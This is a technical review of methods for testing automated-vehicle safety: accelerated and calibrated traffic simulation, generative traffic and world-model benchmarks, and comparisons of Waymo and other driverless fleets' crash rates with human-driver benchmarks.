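Most 400 m runs contain no critical state, so the training could delete them entirely. Almost every 25 km trip contains at least one, so the training deleted only 8.8% of the trips of that length. The share of individual steps deleted hardly changed with distance, so at 25 km, filtering out whole uneventful trips would have removed far less driving than deleting individual steps did.

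Longer trips also reduced the speed-up. On three lanes, natural simulation needed about 40 million km of driving for both 400 m and 25 km trips. The altered simulation needed about 18,000 km with 400 m trips but 45,000 km with 25 km trips. The speed-up of 940 on full-length trips is still far better than the fixed rules would probably achieve with ε at 0.5.

The team also simulated a busy four-armed roundabout in Germany. The altered environment needed 3,760 tests instead of 8.91 million, a speed-up of about 2,400 times.

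The 2021 and 2023 speed-ups are not directly comparable. On a motorway, the rule-based vehicle needed 44 million natural tests in the 2021 paper and 190 million in the 2023 two-lane tests, so the simulated traffic must have produced crashes at different rates.

### A real car among virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware. It drove on two empty tracks in Michigan: a 4 km motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and the urban streets at Mcity. A simulator generated the other vehicles and made them respond to the real car's movements, so collisions with them caused no damage.

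The crash rate estimate reached a relative half-width of 30% after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues calculated that the same precision would have taken about 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic, so the altered tests were more than 100,000 times faster.

For so few tests to give precise estimates, about one test in six on the motorway track and one in five at Mcity must have ended in a crash, even with equal weights. Each estimate may therefore rest on only about 25 crashes, and such a small sample could miss a rare type of crash with a large weight.

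Feng and colleagues named several limits of the study:

- **Simplified drivers.** With the full traffic model, each track test would still have needed around 10,000 loops. The team instead used randomised versions of standard formulas for following other cars and changing lanes, so the crash rates on the tracks do not describe real traffic.
- **No test of perception.** The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds, and did not have to detect them with its own sensors. The team could add virtual vehicles to the camera images, but the driving decisions used the radio data.
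- **Few kinds of variation.** The tests varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They did not cover other conditions that affect driving, such as weather, temporary roadworks or traffic rules.

The simulation also assumed that background vehicles complete a lane change in one second, and the learned test altered only one vehicle at a time. Feng and colleagues thought the method would be straightforward to extend to several vehicles, but each additional vehicle would add more weights to multiply.

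### Extensions and problems since 2023

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the 2021 method's stand-in for the vehicle under test may handle a situation safely when the real vehicle does not. The criticality is then zero, so the test does not make that situation more common. As with the unexpected crashes in the cut-in example, a short test would probably miss the crash, and the estimated rate would be too low.

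Yang and colleagues used several stand-ins for the real vehicle, each with different weaknesses, and combined their crash chances in a weighted average. As test results arrived, their method estimated the real vehicle's crash chances with a simpler form of dense reinforcement learning, concentrating on situations where the estimates differed most from the weighted average. It then adjusted the weights to match these estimates. In simulated overtaking with three vehicles, this was more efficient than both testing in natural traffic and the 2021 method. A weakness in the real vehicle that none of the stand-ins shares would still be hard to find.

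In 2026 the Michigan team included the environment in a proposed safety assessment for automated vehicles, which combines the Behavioral Competency Test with a Driving Intelligence Test that measures a crash rate over whole trips. Liu and colleagues describe the Driving Intelligence Test as using the 2021 criticality formula, with a model of human driving as the stand-in, rather than the trained network of 2023.

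They ran a newer version of Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, which took 936 hours of computing. Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. The laps also revealed faults in normal driving:

- Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers who joined a roundabout without giving way. It reacted only once they were in its path, and this caused several crashes.
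- It predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through the junction, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. It stopped to give way and blocked the traffic behind it.
- It got stuck on a roundabout, as mentioned earlier. The developers fixed this fault after the team reported it.

The crash rate was high enough to measure without much acceleration. At 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, natural simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. A vehicle as safe as a human driver would need about 10 million miles to produce as many. Altered traffic saves the most time in testing such a safe vehicle, but a mistake in the stand-in also matters most there, because the vehicle's remaining crashes may happen in situations that the stand-in handles well.

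If natural traffic in the 2023 track tests at Mcity needed 21 million tests to produce about 30 crashes, Autoware crashed about 1.4 times per million tests. The 2026 rate is roughly a thousand or more times as high, depending on the length of a test. The route, the version of Autoware and the simulated drivers all changed between the two studies, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered most.

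The 2026 test would also be hard to reproduce from its published formula. Liu and colleagues set ε to 3,000 and multiply it by the normalised criticality, which can give a probability far above 1. They say this follows the 2021 settings, but the 2021 paper used ε values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The printed formula must omit a step or use ε for something else.

Feng is an author of both follow-ups, so neither is an independent replication. Liu and colleagues also repeated the test with a real Lincoln on the Mcity track, again giving the car the exact positions of virtual vehicles. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. Liu and colleagues consider realistic simulation of sensor data and of drivers to be among the biggest remaining challenges.

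## Making simulated traffic crash as often as real traffic (2023–2026)

An accelerated test estimates how often a vehicle would crash in the unaltered simulation, so its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. If they create dangerous situations twice as often as real drivers do, the estimated crash rate will be about double the true rate, and running more tests will not correct it. Between 2023 and 2026 the Michigan team therefore adjusted its simulated drivers until they crashed about as often as people do. The latest version's drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Because the team tuned the simulator to those records, the agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it looks.

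### Why driver models get the crash rate wrong

Human drivers crash so rarely that a model must be very precise to match their crash rate. A car at 30 mph covers a mile in two minutes, so a simulator that moves it every 0.4 seconds makes 300 decisions per mile. Three crashes per million miles is then one crash per 100 million decisions. A model that made one crash-causing decision in every million would crash 100 times too often, but comparing it with almost any recording of normal traffic would not reveal the problem.

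The recordings contain too few crashes to teach a model this precision. The simulator also feeds each predicted position back into the model, so small errors build up and the cars can drift into arrangements that no recording contains. Learned models therefore tend to produce far too many crashes. Models built from hand-written rules can produce too few, because the usual car-following formulas keep a safe gap by design. If simulated drivers leave more space at a roundabout than real drivers do, an automated vehicle will meet too few close encounters and seem safer than it is.

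### Letting a measured share of crashes through

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralNDE, a learned model of traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, where a roadside system had recorded vehicle positions 2.5 times a second. Its neural network uses the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement to predict where each one will go next. A second network was trained to distinguish simulated paths from recorded ones, and the first was trained to make that harder.

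On its own, this network crashed several orders of magnitude too often. Yan and colleagues added a check at every 0.4-second step. If the predicted movements would make two vehicles overlap, a further network usually shifts them to nearby safe positions. Occasionally the simulator accepts the prediction and lets the crash happen. The team set the probability of accepting a crash in two stages:

1. Use one probability for all types of crash, run the simulation, and multiply the probability by the real crash rate ÷ the simulated crash rate. Repeat until the two rates agree.
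2. For each type of crash, multiply the probability by that type's real share of crashes ÷ its simulated share.

For example, if accepting 1% of predicted crashes produces twice the real crash rate, the next run accepts 0.5%. If rear-end collisions then make up 40% of simulated crashes but 20% of real ones, the probability of accepting a predicted rear-end collision falls to 0.25%.

After this calibration, about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types also agreed with police reports from 2016 to 2020. Both results mostly confirm that the calibration worked, since it targeted these numbers.

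The better evidence comes from quantities that Yan and colleagues did not tune. They estimated each simulated crash's severity from the vehicles' change in speed, and the distribution of severities was close to that in the police reports. Distances under 10 m between vehicles and post-encroachment times (PET) were also close to the real ones. A simulator with the right number of crashes but the wrong events leading up to them would probably have failed at least one of these comparisons.

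The simulated crashes are those left after some of a neural network's mistakes are removed, and they may not resemble human mistakes. Yan and colleagues also compared simulated crashes with real ones at only one site. They modelled a German roundabout too, but compared only normal driving there. When they joined a roundabout to a junction to make a small road network, they used traffic from another simulator in place of real data. Repeating the full method elsewhere would require detailed recordings and several years of crash records for each place.

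### Simulated drivers who overlook another vehicle

The team's later simulator, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gives road users specific failings, each defined by a condition that makes it possible, the behaviour that follows, and a probability. For instance, a rear-end collision becomes possible when a vehicle less than 20 m ahead is at least 5 m/s slower. Other failings make a pedestrian run across the road on a red light or a cyclist swerve.

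Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation in which each driver has some probability, at every time step, of briefly ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles. Ignoring the car ahead can lead to a rear-end collision, ignoring one in the next lane to a dangerous cut-in, and ignoring one on a crossing road to a collision at a junction.

The approach draws on a US study of crash causes, which divides the driver errors behind crashes into these classes:

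| Class of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Not noticing another car |
| Decision | 33% | Misjudging a gap |
| Performance | 11% | Steering too sharply |
| Sleep | 7% | Falling asleep at the wheel |

These are shares of crashes, so they do not show how often drivers make each error without crashing. The team needs that frequency for the simulator and can only find it by calibration. Ignoring a neighbour is also mainly a recognition error. Liu and colleagues describe no separate mechanism for a driver who sees the other car but misjudges the gap, or for one who falls asleep and does not react at all. Ignoring a neighbour also cannot explain why a driver runs off an empty road.

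### Rescaling the errors to fit crash records

The calibration starts by working out how many crashes of each type each error causes. It then looks for a factor by which to multiply each error's probability, so that the simulated crash types come as close as possible to the real ones. The quantity to minimise is:

total mismatch = sum over crash types of |simulated rate − real rate|

The next table shows an invented case with two errors, in crashes per million miles.

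| Crash type | From ignoring the car ahead | From ignoring crossing traffic | Simulated total | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Angle | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the first error by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 removes the mismatch. Rear-end crashes become 1.0 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.6, and angle crashes become 0.2 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The arithmetic assumes that doubling how often an error occurs doubles the crashes it causes. This fails when a crash needs two mistakes, such as one driver pulling out without looking and another noticing too late. Doubling the frequency of both errors would make that crash four times as common. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only for small changes. They keep every factor between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again with the new probabilities, and repeat the calculation. The straight-line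 formula is therefore only a way to choose the next adjustment, and the quality of the fit is judged from the last simulation.

Even if a simulation fits the crash records well, its drivers may not be making the same errors as real drivers. If there are at least as many kinds of error as types of crash, several mixtures of errors may fit the records about equally well.

Simulated traffic on a virtual version of Mcity had 2.93 crashes per million miles. The mix of crash types and the kinds of road where they happened also resembled records from Ann Arbor. Liu and colleagues give no confidence interval for the simulated rate. Measuring it to within 2% in ordinary simulation would take about 9,600 crashes and more than 3 billion miles, so such close agreement with the real crash rate may be partly luck.

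### Testing Autoware in the calibrated traffic

For the Driving Intelligence Test, Liu and colleagues put Autoware into a version of this traffic in which dangerous manoeuvres were more common. The test took place in a simulated Mcity with six signalled junctions and three roundabouts. Conditions were easy, with daylight, sun or cloud, and a 30 mph limit. Each run ended when Autoware finished the lap or crashed.

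Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The crashes included head-on, angle, sideswipe and rear-end collisions.

The "1,000 times" figure depends partly on which human crash rate is used. Sun and colleagues had earlier reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware and compared it with a human rate of 1.86 per million miles instead of 3.00. The table shows the ratio for each combination of rates.

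| Autoware's estimated rate | Against 1.86 human crashes per million miles | Against 3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.16 per thousand miles (Sun and colleagues) | 2,240 times | 1,390 times |
| 3.01 per thousand miles (Liu and colleagues) | 1,620 times | 1,000 times |

The ratio depends more on which human rate is used than on which of the two runs is used. Both papers report 936 hours of computing, but Sun and colleagues count about 6,000 laps and Liu and colleagues about 3,500. The 3.01 figure also appears in the version Liu and colleagues released in May 2025, so it probably describes Autoware as it was by early that year. Autoware crashed far too often on any of these figures, but the differences would matter for a vehicle close to the human rate.

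The severity scale for Autoware's crashes starts at speed differences of 0 to 5 mph. Many collisions this minor between human drivers never appear in police records, so the ratio uses a broader definition of a crash for Autoware than for human drivers.

The laps exposed three faults that the report has already touched on, and the details help to show why a whole-trip test found them:

- **Stopping for good on a roundabout.** Another car edged slightly into Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware planned a new route to keep clear, which triggered a software error, and it never moved off again. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position.
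- **Not slowing for drivers who failed to give way.** Autoware reacted only once they were in its path, and then weakly. In the companion Behavioral Competency Test, its average braking was at most 0.5 m/s² in 96 of 102 collisions with a car joining a roundabout.
- **Giving way to a car that had a red light.** Autoware was turning left on green when it stopped in the junction and blocked the traffic behind. The software's manual already listed the cause, a prediction module that ignores traffic lights.

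Sun and colleagues describe a crash that needed two unlikely events in a row. A car cut in sharply, and Autoware braked to a complete stop. It then set off so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. Autoware would have passed a test that began with the cut-in and ended once it had avoided the first car.

### Why matching totals are not enough

The calibration and the check used the same crash records, so the close fit shows only that the optimisation reached its targets, as it did for NeuralNDE. A harder test would fit the simulator to one city, or to the first few years of records, and then predict crashes in another city or in later years.

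The fit also gives little information about dangerous encounters that end without a crash, which an automated vehicle may handle quite differently from a person. The two invented simulations below both match the human crash rate.

| | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters per million miles | 300 | 30 |
| Encounters in which a human driver crashes | 1% | 10% |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
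| Crashes per million miles for a vehicle that fails in 5% of encounters | 15 | 1.5 |

The automated vehicle looks five times as dangerous as human drivers in A and twice as safe in B. Comparing near misses would tell A and B apart, because A has 297 per million miles and B has 27. Yan and colleagues made that comparison for their roundabout, but Liu and colleagues report none for the new simulator. They also had no real data for checking its traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

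The target of 3.00 crashes per million miles may be too low for Mcity, because it is an average for all of Michigan and the simulated route packs junctions and roundabouts closely together. The Ann Arbor roundabout's rate of 1.21 crashes per 10,000 km equals about 195 per million miles, or 65 times the state average. The comparison is rough, because that roundabout is unusually dangerous and its rate counts only the short distance driven inside it. But a real street network as dense as Mcity would probably have more crashes per mile than Michigan as a whole. Simulated drivers who match the state average there may be too careful, which would make the vehicle under test look safer.

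The simulator gave Autoware the positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights, so the estimate also leaves out crashes that begin with a missed pedestrian or a misread signal. This omission is becoming more important because end-to-end systems drive from camera images and cannot use a list of positions.

### Scoring generative traffic models

Other groups have trained much larger models on recorded traffic. Many predict each road user's next short movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. The most common benchmark is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a model receives the start of a recorded scene and simulates up to 128 road users for eight seconds, 32 times. The evaluator then uses the 32 simulations to estimate how probable the recorded outcome was.

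*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists the nine features that the score combines, including speed, distance to the nearest object, time to collision (TTC), collisions and leaving the road. The score runs from 0 to 1, and SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written driving rules, scored 0.653.

A model can score well without crashing at a realistic rate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a network trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, but it collided more often than models that scored 0.725 after learning mainly by driving among copies of themselves.

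The short length of the clips helps explain this. In eight seconds at 30 mph, a car covers a fifteenth of a mile. A model that crashed 100 times as often as Michigan drivers would have a collision in about 1 of every 50,000 such clips. In 32 simulations of the same car, the chance of at least one collision would be about 1 in 1,600. For nearly every car, the model's results would be indistinguishable from those of a model with the correct crash rate.

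The score can penalise safe driving. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise made a recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. Simulated cars that stayed on the road scored worse because they did not reproduce the false collision. The evaluator also reports rates of collisions, road departures and traffic violations, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026). These rates are easier to interpret than the score, but they are measured per eight-second clip, so they are hard to compare with crashes per mile.

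### Generating crashes on purpose

Some models are designed to produce crashes, and their developers judge realism by what the crashes look like. *CCFM* (2026) compares the acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of simulated cars with recorded values. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compares the relative positions of the cars with those in real crash data. Both also report a collision rate, but this is the share of simulated runs that end in a crash, so a higher rate means the model is better at producing crashes.

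*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with real crashes. Its system, CrashSim, starts from ordinary city scenes. A model that interprets images and text picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash, and the system looks up a similar crash reconstructed from SHRP 2. A traffic generator then adapts that crash to the scene.

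Peng and colleagues checked two aspects of the result:

- **The mix of crash types.** They measured total variation distance, which is the share of crashes that would have to change type for two mixes to agree. It was 9.3%, and 28.1% without the model that interprets the scene.
- **The moments before impact.** Emergency reactions took up 22% of the simulated sequence, compared with 32% in real crashes. Without the reconstructed crashes as a guide, the figure was 12%. Two earlier generators produced cars that mostly kept accelerating into the collision.

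Lane-change crashes were still too common because the original scenes contained many cars driving side by side. CrashSim is not calibrated the way NeuralNDE and TeraSim are, so its more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes can be used to compare driving software but not to estimate how often any of them would happen.

### World models that generate the camera images

World models also generate what the vehicle's sensors would record as the scene unfolds, which would let engineers test perception. *Apollo World* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, combines generated camera and laser-scanner data with simulated road users who react to the vehicle under test. It can simulate entire taxi rides.

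Baidu's training penalizes simulated road users 10 points for a collision and 2 for coming too close to another road user. During simulation, software checks every predicted movement, and a simpler planner takes over if the movement would cause a collision. NeuralNDE has a similar safeguard, but Yan and colleagues let a measured share of crashes through. Apollo World's description mentions no such share. Engineers can switch off the planner or make road users more aggressive, but neither setting bases the number of dangerous encounters on real traffic.

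Researchers have mostly evaluated the generated video on its appearance. *VehDyn* (2026) reports that they at first relied on scores that compare the statistics of generated and real images or video, and on tests of driving software on the generated material. *WorldLens* (2025) rates each clip from 1 to 10 for physical plausibility, with the lowest rating for clips in which cars teleport or pass through each other. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports a quality score of 78.0 on 118 driving videos, but shows rare road users and unusual weather only in individual examples.

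Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, assembled 25,000 synthetic and 12,000 real collision sequences and developed software that reconstructs the vehicles' movements from video and checks whether the collision obeys basic physics. For example, a video might show a car hitting a stationary car of the same mass at 10 m/s and continuing at 10 m/s, while the second car moves off at 5 m/s. This is impossible because total momentum would have risen by 50% and kinetic energy by 25%.

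Chen and colleagues found that videos with high visual quality often contained serious violations of this kind. Their physical measures also agreed better with people's judgements of realism than the usual visual quality scores did.

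## Crash rates of driverless fleets against human benchmarks (2016–2026)

Human crash rates serve as a target for simulators and a benchmark for driverless fleets on public roads. The benchmark should match the fleet data in how a crash is defined and where the driving takes place. An early comparison in 2016 covered 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

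The company reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. An independent study found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark, and the cars have not yet driven enough miles for a firm comparison of fatal crashes.

### Google's test cars in 2016

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), commissioned by Google, compared the crash rates of Google's test cars with those of human drivers. *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) began with the raw rates, which were 8.7 crashes per million miles for the test cars and 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally. These rates are not directly comparable, because California required companies to report every crash of a test car, however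 minor, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported.

The team graded Google's crashes on the SHRP 2 severity scale and kept only levels I and II, which cover crashes that people would normally report. This gave a rate of 3.2 crashes per million miles. The team also raised the national rate to 4.2 by adding an estimate of unreported crashes. The SHRP 2 rates, adjusted for drivers' age, were higher than Google's at every level compared. The team left out level IV, low-risk tyre strikes, because most drivers would not call them crashes.

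A rate of 3.2 crashes per million miles over 1.3 million miles is only about four crashes. The 95% Poisson interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 8 per million miles, which easily includes the human rate of 4.2. VTTI (2016) therefore found too much uncertainty to say with strong confidence that the cars had fewer severe crashes. It was more confident about level III crashes, which are more frequent.

The national rate of 1.9 counts crashes, while a fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles. If the 4.2 also counts crashes, the equivalent rate per vehicle is about 7.6, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. In that case, the comparison made Google's cars look worse relative to human drivers than a per-vehicle comparison would have.

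### How researchers build a human benchmark

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. To calculate the human benchmark, the company counts the vehicles involved in police-reported crashes in state databases and divides by the miles that people drove in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, since the comparison covers surface streets. For its own fleet, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo and those in which the car was legally parked, because police data would not count such a vehicle either.

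The next step corrects the human benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so each reported crash represents 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.47, actual crashes. Waymo applies this correction to injury crashes but not to airbag deployments or serious injuries. No estimate of underreporting exists for airbag crashes, but some probably go unreported, which would make the airbag benchmark slightly too low.

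The last step adjusts the benchmark for where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 3, but a fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. Waymo calls this a dynamic benchmark and calculates it by dividing the map into small squares. The benchmark changes as the service expands. In San Francisco, the injury benchmark was 7.47 per million miles in Waymo's figures to December 2025 and 6.71 in its figures to June 2026.

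In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by narrowing the driverless count instead of adding crashes to the human count. They work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, trying to ignore the vehicles' expensive sensors and company branding. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159 crashes (22%).

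Their human rates cover whole urban areas and are not weighted by where Waymo drives. The table compares these rates with Waymo's injury-crash benchmarks, after removing the 32% correction from Waymo's figures.

| City | Waymo's benchmark, per million miles | The same without the correction | Teoh and colleagues' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
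| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two methods nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. The San Francisco urban area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city during the years Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the streets its cars used, but the company's largest reduction then depends on the weighting. Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco would be a 64% reduction instead of 90% if compared with the lower rate, using the same 32% correction.

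Human crash rates can also be estimated from recordings of drivers, without police data. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) wanted such recordings because national crash files describe where crashes happened, but mileage files lack the same detail, according to its *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023). Carol Flannagan and colleagues recorded ride-hail drivers in San Francisco over 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018, on roads with speed limits up to about 35 mph. Two recording systems ran at once, and some cars belonged to both fleets, so the researchers could compare what each system detected. They then used a statistical model to account for missed crashes.

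Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* put the human crash rate at 64.9 per million miles, or one crash every 15,400 miles. Cruise was a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, which also took part in the study. Only 66 of the crashes were at level 2 or worse, meaning roughly that they carried a meaningful risk of injury, which gives a rate of 11.8 per million miles. Cruise also halved the overall rate to estimate crashes for which the human driver was mainly responsible, assuming that responsibility splits evenly rather than reviewing every crash.

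Liability insurance claims are a fourth source and, unlike crash counts, reflect who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims against the company with claims against human drivers, matched by postcode. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

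The next table collects the benchmarks.

| Source | Drivers and roads | What counts as a crash | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues | United States, all roads | Police-reported | 1.9 |
| Blanco and colleagues | United States, all roads | Including unreported crashes | 4.2 |
| SHRP 2, early count | Volunteers at six US sites | Levels I and II | 7.7 |
| Cruise | Ride-hail drivers, San Francisco | Any crash | 64.9 |
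| Cruise | Ride-hail drivers, San Francisco | Level 2 or worse | 11.8 |
| Teoh and colleagues | Four urban areas, no freeways | Police-reported | 4.06 |
| Teoh and colleagues | Four urban areas, no freeways | Police-reported, with a death | 0.022 |
| Waymo | Five cities, no freeways, weighted | Any injury, with the 32% correction | 3.77 |
| Waymo | Five cities, no freeways, weighted | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 |
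| Waymo | Five cities, no freeways, weighted | Serious injury or death | 0.21 |

In San Francisco alone, ride-hail drivers' rate for crashes of any kind is 27 times the rate for police-reported crashes that Teoh and colleagues calculated (2.40). A company could therefore choose a benchmark that makes almost any fleet look good or bad.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's miles come from Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). The cars have no human driver on board, but remote staff can advise them in unusual situations. The crash counts in the table below were calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals use the Poisson distribution and treat the benchmark as exact, so they don't account for any error in the 32% correction or the weighting by place.

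| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 13 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The choice of benchmark affects the injury figure more than chance does. Applying Teoh and colleagues' urban rates to Waymo's miles in the four cities they cover gives a reduction of about 68% with the 32% correction for unreported crashes, and about 53% without it. The uncorrected figure is harsh on Waymo because it compares every injury alleged in a Waymo crash with only the human injury crashes reported to police.

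The result for the most serious category is based on three crashes. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks a case as "unknown" until the report arrives, so one or two late reports could change the percentage. The evidence for some cities is even weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

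Earlier company studies also found crash rates below human benchmarks. Kusano et al. (2023) found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles, against a benchmark of 2.80. The paper's first version gave 0.41, a difference of about one crash at that mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

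The newest figures show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The gap is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, at 88 compared with 169. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a careful driver can do less to prevent being hit from behind.

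Teoh and colleagues provide the main independent check. They counted 64 police-reportable crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68% reduction, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. There was no reduction in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

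In rear-end collisions, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the worry that cautious cars attract rear-end collisions by braking unexpectedly. The three crashes with cyclists were too few to show a difference in either direction.

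### What the miles say about deaths

Federal reports up to December 2024 list no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos. At the human rate of 0.022 vehicles in fatal crashes per million miles, about 1.1 would be expected over 50 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

By June 2026 the number of fatal crashes expected of human drivers over Waymo's mileage had risen to about 6. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. It has had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so roughly three is the most that could have been fatal, provided that none of the "unknown" crashes was. If none of the three was fatal, human drivers would match that record only about once in 400 times. If all three were fatal, human drivers would do as well about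 15% of the time, which is too often to support a firm conclusion.

Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. But their figure uses the national death rate for all roads, while Waymo's miles come from city streets and exclude freeways.

For indirect evidence, Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the danger, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result follows partly from the software's design, because many of these crashes began with speeding or drunk driving, neither of which applies to the software.

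### Fleets without published mileage

No other US operator publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison. Cruise reported reaching a million driverless miles in 2023, but it stopped driverless service that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes in Cruise's driverless operation and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, including those with a human supervisor, but these counts can't be converted into crash rates without more mileage data.

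Researchers can also compare the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort operators' accounts of crashes into the crash types used in the national police-reported sample. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. This comparison cannot establish whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall, and Waymo's cars dominate the driverless data.

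### Event rates from 3.44 billion truck miles

A commercial recording system has produced a far larger human benchmark for heavy trucks than any research study. *Naturalistic Driving Data Baseline for Automated Driving System-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2021), a report for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, used event recordings from 3.44 billion miles of driving, about 100 times the distance in SHRP 2. Researchers at Virginia Tech obtained the data from a company that makes driver-monitoring systems.

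FMCSA's *Two Years of Human Truck Driving Performance Data* reports 3,781 crashes in the recordings from August 2016 to August 2018, or 1.1 per million miles, with a margin of error of about 3%. That was enough crashes for the researchers to calculate separate rates for nine named highways, such as Interstate 10. The public can query the data by road, driver behaviour and conditions.

Even a dataset this large can miss events, because its crash data consist of selected events rather than continuous video. A light contact that set off no trigger would probably leave no record. The figure of 1.1 is therefore hard to compare with SHRP 2's 44, which includes kerb strikes and covers cars on all kinds of road.

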